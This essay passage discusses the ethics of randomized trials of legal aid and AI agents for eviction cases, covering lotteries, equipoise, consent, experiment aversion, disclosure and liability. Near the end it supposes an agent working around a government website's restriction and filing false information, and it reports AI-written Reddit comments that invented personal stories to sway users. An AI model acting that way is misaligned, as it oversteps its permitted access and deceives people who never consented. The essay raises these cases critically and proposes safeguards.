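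Zhang and colleagues report that, in the main federal districts they studied, the number of self-represented cases filed by non-prisoners grew by 62% between fiscal 2019 and 2025, while cases with lawyers fell by 3%. AI is probably only part of the reason, but a trial that offered a chatbot to a few hundred plaintiffs could not have shown how such growth would affect the courts.

Rents may also respond. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies*, Abramson (2026) models a rental market in which making evictions harder raises landlords' costs, which raises rents. In the model, stronger protections leave renters less secure overall, mainly because tenants who fall behind tend to have lasting money problems that delay seldom solves. Rental assistance makes renters more secure. If the model is right, an agent that mainly delays evictions could do harm at scale that an individual trial would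 never detect, while one that helps tenants get rent money could do good. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, and some of the agent's benefits, such as correcting a landlord's mistaken claim, aren't clearly either delay or rental assistance.

Randomizing entire courthouses would capture some of these changes, because the team could compare all tenants in each place, including those who never used the agent. The team would also need to track judges' caseloads and landlords' filings. The trial would still miss changes that spread further, such as a new state law or higher rents across a metropolitan area. Measuring those would require comparing whole cities over several years, usually without random assignment.

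## The ethics of randomizing help

A tenant facing eviction phones a legal aid office and qualifies for free representation. A lawyer there could take the case, but the office turns the tenant away because a computer made that choice at random. Some of the offices that Greiner and Pattanayak approached about trials called this "heartless", and it is the strongest objection to running them.

### Too few lawyers to go around

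The usual reply is that the office would have turned away just as many people without the lottery. Greiner and Pattanayak cite a 2009 finding by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid across the US, that its programs turn away one person for every person they help. If the Harvard students had picked their 78 clients themselves, they would still have refused 129 others, though not necessarily the same people.

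Randomizing help made the refusals harder for staff to ignore. An office can hold down demand by taking calls for only a few hours a week, and its staff never learn about the people who didn't get through. In a trial, staff interview each person before the lottery, so they know whom they are refusing. "We can see the blood now," an instructor at one office told the researchers. An interview that ends in a refusal also takes up the caller's time and disappoints their hopes, which is a good reason to keep it short.

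Critics have compared such trials to randomizing parachutes on a falling plane. *Overcoming obstacles to experiments in legal practice*, a Harvard Law School news article about a paper by Greiner and two colleagues, reports Greiner's reply that sometimes there aren't enough parachutes. A lottery may then be fairer than letting someone choose who gets one.

Legal aid lawyers can respond that they would choose well by helping those who need it most, which could mean the people whose results a lawyer is most likely to change. There is little evidence that lawyers can identify these people. The Harvard students' ratings of each case did not make the trial's estimates more precise. In Massachusetts, the legal aid office that screened tenants individually had far better results than the one that waited for calls, but the two courts also differed in other ways. The double lottery described earlier,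 in which lawyers choose the clients in one group and clients in the other are chosen at random, would test this ability directly.

Need could also mean having the most to lose. A lottery might pass over a tenant with three children and pick one with none. Greiner and Pattanayak reply that the stakes should guide the choice only once we know that the help raises the chance of a good result. Their reply isn't fully convincing, because if a lawyer is about equally likely to help either tenant, it makes sense to favor the family with more to lose, even before anyone has measured the effect.

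A weighted lottery can give people with greater need a better chance of getting help. Suppose an office has 45 places for 100 eligible tenants, 40 of whom have children. It could give tenants with children a 75% chance and the others a 25% chance, which fills 30 + 15 = 45 places. An equal lottery would help only about 18 of the 40 families with children. The researchers would then compare tenants who got a place with those who didn't, separately for tenants with and without children. The office can also take the most urgent cases before the lottery begins, though the trial will then give no information about them.

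Scarcity is a weaker reason to randomize help when the help comes from AI. A lawyer who takes one client has less time for the next, but software can serve another person cheaply. The AI model in the Kenyan clinics cost about 4 cents per patient. If a court could offer an agent to every tenant, a lottery would deny the control group help it could have had. Scarcity may still justify a lottery if there are too few lawyers to check the agent's drafts. Otherwise, the case for a trial depends on not knowing whether the agent helps.

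### Whose uncertainty counts

Medical researchers use the term equipoise for real uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better for participants. Greiner gives the example of a risk score that judges might use when deciding on bail. If nobody knows whether judges decide better with the score or without it, Greiner says, randomizing a defendant does no harm. This is slightly too strong, because one group may turn out to have done worse, though nobody could have told the defendants beforehand which group to prefer.

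Most doctors have a hunch about which treatment is better, so requiring every doctor to be completely undecided would prevent most trials. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed that a trial is acceptable if experts in the profession disagree about which treatment is better, even if each of them is confident.

Freedman's test is harder to apply when nearly everyone in a profession is confident but few have checked. In *Overcoming Obstacles to Experiments in Legal Practice*, Lynch, Greiner and Cohen (2020) argue that this is common in law, where judges, lawyers and legal aid providers often fail to study their own practices and are particularly averse to randomized trials. They blame cultural barriers as well as practical ones. Better evidence could inform bail decisions, how lawyers are allocated and when mediation is compulsory. Greiner's research group, the Access to Justice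 Lab, is blunter in its mission statement, which holds that US law recognizes only the pronouncements of legal elites and each lawyer's or judge's own experience as sources of truth about what works (quoted in Above the Law, *The Legal Profession's Resistance To Evidence In Addressing Access To Justice*, 2017).

People often ask Greiner, "How can you deprive someone of a lawyer in an eviction case?" They assume that the lawyer would make a difference, which is what the randomized trial is meant to find out.

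An expert's confidence should count to the extent that it has a good basis. Doctors had plausible reasons for prescribing the heart drugs that a trial later linked to more deaths, and programmers were wrong about whether AI was saving them time even after using it. Untested confidence is therefore a poor reason to refuse a trial. But the lack of a trial doesn't prove there is real uncertainty. For example, a court doesn't need a control group to know that it should tell tenants the correct date of their hearing.

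Uncertainty about one outcome is also not enough to justify randomizing help. After rent assistance ended in Memphis, researchers could reasonably doubt that lawyers prevented many evictions. Yet 42% of the tenants surveyed preferred a lawyer to $1,000, often because they expected less stress. For those tenants, a lawyer and an email about their rights were not equally good. Scarcity is a better justification for that trial than equipoise, because the program could not have given everyone a lawyer.

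Some opponents of trials worry less about the participants than about later clients, who could lose services if politicians seize on a disappointing result. The legal aid expert Richard Zorza, whom Greiner and Pattanayak quote, conceded that nobody could rule this out, but thought the risk called for "more and better research". Providers can reduce the risk by agreeing with the researchers before the trial on what a null result would and would not mean.

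### Consent and safeguards in practice

In the Harvard trial, students read callers a script that a university ethics committee had approved, and the researchers later confirmed each person's consent by letter. The few callers who refused to take part got the same list of other legal services as those who lost the lottery. A caller who wanted the Bureau's help therefore had to enter the lottery, so consent was less free than it sounds. But if the Bureau had represented everyone who refused, callers would have had good reason to refuse, and fewer places would have been left for those who accepted the lottery.

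The Memphis program had to notify tenants who were not selected. Caspi and Rafkin thought it more ethical to include some information about their rights in court than to send only a refusal. This was considerate and probably had little effect on the comparison. But in the Arizona study, tenants who received self-help information ended up owing more, which is a reason to test even that kind of help.

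Agweyu and colleagues obtained approval for the Kenyan trial from an ethics committee, two county governments and a national science commission. The country's medical device regulator decided that the software was outside its remit. Clinical officers and patients gave written consent. Guardians signed for children, and those aged 12 to 18 also gave their own agreement. Patients learned during the consent process that AI software would assist clinicians, but not which group their officer was in. Only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined.

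The researchers left out people who needed emergency care and those unable to consent because of impaired mental capacity. This protected patients who could not make a free choice, but the trial therefore can't show whether the tool is safe for them. An eviction trial would face the same problem with tenants in crisis, who may be the most likely to be confused by an agent's advice.

A trial too small to answer its question also raises an ethical problem, because it asks people to accept random assignment for little benefit to anyone. After the Kenyan safety board's first meeting, the trial's sponsor commissioned an analysis of how many additional patients would be needed to study deaths and hospital admissions. The estimate was more than 100,000, and the sponsor and others involved decided not to extend the trial. That decision was reasonable, but it left the question of rare harms open.

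### The asylum trial that never ran

Greiner and Pattanayak also tried to set up a trial with an organization that helps people already in the US apply for asylum. The organization wanted to take part, but assessing each potential client took about a day of a lawyer's time. If it could represent 50 people, a lottery that made offers to half would have required it to assess 100, and lawyers would have worked about 50 extra days assessing people the organization then turned away. The researchers could not afford this without a large grant.

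Measuring the outcome was an even harder problem. The researchers wanted to know whether people who did not get an offer ever applied for asylum. Some had no valid Social Security number, so the only way to find out was to give immigration authorities their names, birthdays and possibly addresses. That could have led the government to start deporting them. The researchers abandoned the trial.

Even a study without a lottery would have had to give the authorities the same names to learn what happened to people the organization had turned away, so the lottery was not the obstacle. An AI agent that asks tenants about their work, family or immigration status would collect equally dangerous information, and its logs could reveal more than a court record does. The team should find out who could demand those logs before the agent starts asking questions.

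### Approving of both options but not the comparison

Some resistance to trials may come from a dislike of experiments themselves. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked 5,873 people across 16 studies to judge decisions like those of a hospital director who wants to prevent infections. Depending on the version, the director prints safety steps on doctors' badges, puts them on posters, or randomly assigns patients to one or the other to see which works better.

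Each person rated one of the three decisions from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Heck, Chabris and colleagues later showed new participants all three (*Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, 2020).

| Average rating | Badges for everyone | Posters for everyone | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person rated one decision (2019) | 3.93 | 4.35 | 2.74 |
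| Each person rated all three (2020) | 3.85 | 4.13 | 3.33 |

In the 2019 studies, the pattern also appeared among health professionals and in six of seven nonmedical examples. In coded comments from four of the studies, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about imposing a policy on everyone, although nobody in that version had consented either. About a tenth of participants believed the experts already knew, or should have known, what worked.

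Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, gave a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. Serving everyone either dessert upsets 30%, but randomly serving one or the other upsets 60%, even if nobody minds experiments. A fair test therefore compares the experiment with the option each person likes least. In their estimates for seven of the 2019 scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They also objected that the experiment, unlike either policy, makes the hospital director seem to know two ways to save lives while giving each patient just one.

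Heck and colleagues' study partly responded to this criticism. In four of five scenarios, people still rated the experiment below their own least-liked policy. About a quarter objected to the experiment while accepting both policies. Although 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best. In a scenario where patients at a walk-in clinic already got whichever drug the available doctor preferred, 59% ranked the experiment best.

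Nina Mazar, Christian Elbaek and Panagiotis Mitkidis challenged the finding of experiment aversion again in 2023. Their direct replication of an earlier study found the aversion, but they concluded from six altered versions that it does not generalize. In response, *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) argues that the new versions changed too many things at once to show why the results differed. The safest reading is that some people are averse to some experiments, and that a good deal depends on how the experiment is described.

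This research is most relevant to trials that compare two versions of an agent, or compare an agent with a leaflet. It is less relevant to a lottery for lawyers. Many people would also object to giving no tenant a lawyer, so their objection to the trial would be consistent. Heck and colleagues suggest that organizations acknowledge that an untested policy is often a guess. A court could tell tenants that it doesn't yet know whether its agent helps, and they need to know this anyway for their consent to mean much.

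### Releasing an agent without a trial

A court that gives an untested agent to every tenant also risks harming their cases, and it has no control group for detecting that harm. Whether a trial is worth the delay depends largely on how likely the agent is to help and how long the results will stay useful.

Suppose 20,000 tenants a year could use the agent. It will either prevent 3 evictions per 100 tenants or cause 3, so the total effect of a full release is 600 evictions a year in one direction or the other. A trial would give the agent to half the tenants for one year and then reveal the right answer. Without a trial, the court would never find out. The table shows the average number of evictions prevented, allowing for the chance of harm:

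| | 70% chance that the agent helps | 95% chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, each year | 240 | 540 |
| Year of the trial | 120 | 270 |
| Each year after the trial | 420 | 570 |

At 70%, the trial prevents 120 fewer evictions than immediate release in its first year and 180 more in every later year, so it comes out ahead before the end of the second year. At 95%, it prevents 270 fewer in the first year and only 30 more in each later year, so it takes nine years to make up the difference, and few agents will stay the same that long. Immediate release is therefore easier to defend when there is already good evidence of benefit, or when a new model will soon make the result useless. The same is true when mistakes are easy to fix, so a tool that finds the courthouse's opening hours doesn't need a trial, but one that files a tenant's only answer probably does.

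An important objection to judging a trial by its total benefits and harms is that the people harmed during the trial are not the ones who benefit later. A tenant who loses a home in the control group gains nothing from a better service next year. Consent therefore matters even when the total benefits outweigh the harms, and a team should not use its confidence in the agent's future benefits to excuse a serious risk to people now.

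### Company tests and disclosure

Companies routinely test website changes on their users. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms rarely tell users about such tests and don't ask for their consent. The risk is usually minimal because most tests compare wordings or formats. For sensitive or deceptive tests, the review suggests that researchers use a website they control, where they can ask for consent or explain the study afterward. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that people in medicine may regard tests of minor changes to usual care as quality improvement instead of research.

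These distinctions can produce odd incentives, since a company might release a legal agent to everyone without ethics review, while a university would need review to test the same agent on half as many people. It would be more sensible to base the need for review on what could go wrong. Changing how an agent advises someone on whether to settle an eviction case is more serious than changing the color of a button, even if the company calls both product tests. Outside review is especially useful when the people running a test stand to profit from it. Two of the Kenyan trial's researchers held stock options in Penda, which is one reason to value the trial's independent safety board.

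Trials of AI agents also raise the question of whether participants know they are dealing with a machine. In an experiment that became public in 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI to post comments in a Reddit forum where people debate their views. The users did not know that they were in a study or that AI had written the comments, some of which described invented personal experiences. The forum's moderators objected, and the researchers decided not to publish the results.

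Secrecy had a scientific purpose there, since people may argue differently with a machine, but that is a weak excuse for inventing a life story to sway a stranger. The excuse is weaker still for an agent that offers help. An honest provider would disclose the AI in ordinary use, so a trial that hid it would measure the effect of a service nobody should offer. Applicants in the hiring trial in the Philippines learned at the start that the interviewer was an AI. The analysis counted those who refused to continue, so the results included the effect of disclosure. Blind ratings don't require deceiving clients, since only the raters need to be unaware of who did the work.

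### Legal limits and responsibility for mistakes

US states generally reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers. The rules vary, but courts and websites can usually give general legal information, such as the deadline for filing an answer, while advice on how to handle a particular case may require a license. An agent that asks about a tenant's home and recommends a defense is at least close to giving that kind of advice. Neither the tenant's consent nor calling the service research necessarily makes it lawful.

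Having a lawyer approve each draft would reduce the problem, but the trial would then test the agent and lawyer together. Another option is official permission, which Utah's Supreme Court began granting in 2020. It allowed approved providers to offer services that its usual rules would have prohibited, on condition that they report data on harm to consumers. If a state assigned access to such services by lottery, it could learn whether they help people as well as whether people complain.

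Someone also has to be responsible when the agent is wrong. A client can sue a careless lawyer, who often has insurance to cover the loss. If an agent gives a tenant the wrong deadline, the court, the software company and the model's developer might each blame another. US federal rules on research prohibit consent forms that make participants waive their legal rights, but the right to sue does little for someone who has already lost a home. The team should decide in advance who will pay, and have a lawyer ready to ask the judge to reopen the case.

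Deciding when to stop a trial raises a related problem. The Kenyan researchers set no formal rule for stopping early if AI Consult proved effective, because it advised clinicians rather than managing patients itself. An agent that deals directly with tenants has no professional to catch its mistakes, so its trial needs a stricter rule for stopping if it causes harm. Deciding whether to stop for success is harder. If the agent seems to be preventing many evictions halfway through, continuing leaves the control group without it, but stopping too soon could give a false impression of its value. A reasonable compromise is to plan a single interim check with a high threshold for stopping. Schools can give the control group the tutor the following year, but a court can't offer delayed help to tenants who have already moved out.

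### People who never agreed to take part

A tenant can consent to a field trial, but the landlord, the judge and any neighbor the agent names as a witness usually have no say. Some effects on them are an ordinary part of legal help. A landlord has no right to face an opponent without advice, so a stronger legal defense does not wrong the landlord, even if it delays the rent payment. But the tenant's consent does not excuse the harm caused by false statements. If the agent falsely claims that the boiler is broken, the landlord may have to pay someone to disprove it.

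The risk increases when an agent can act on live systems. Suppose a developer tests an agent on the open internet, and the agent works around a restriction on a government website and submits a form containing false information. Even if the damage is small, the people who run the website never agreed to take part in a test and don't know to watch for problems. The developer could prevent this by running its tests without live internet access.

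A field trial has to let the agent act in the real world, because it measures what happens there, but the agent doesn't need unlimited access. In an eviction trial, it could draft a letter to the landlord while a person decides whether to send it, and file documents only through a channel the court has approved. Its messages should identify it as an AI and give the phone number of someone who can correct a mistake. Landlords and witnesses should also be able to report harm to the safety board, since a follow-up survey of tenants wouldn't include them.
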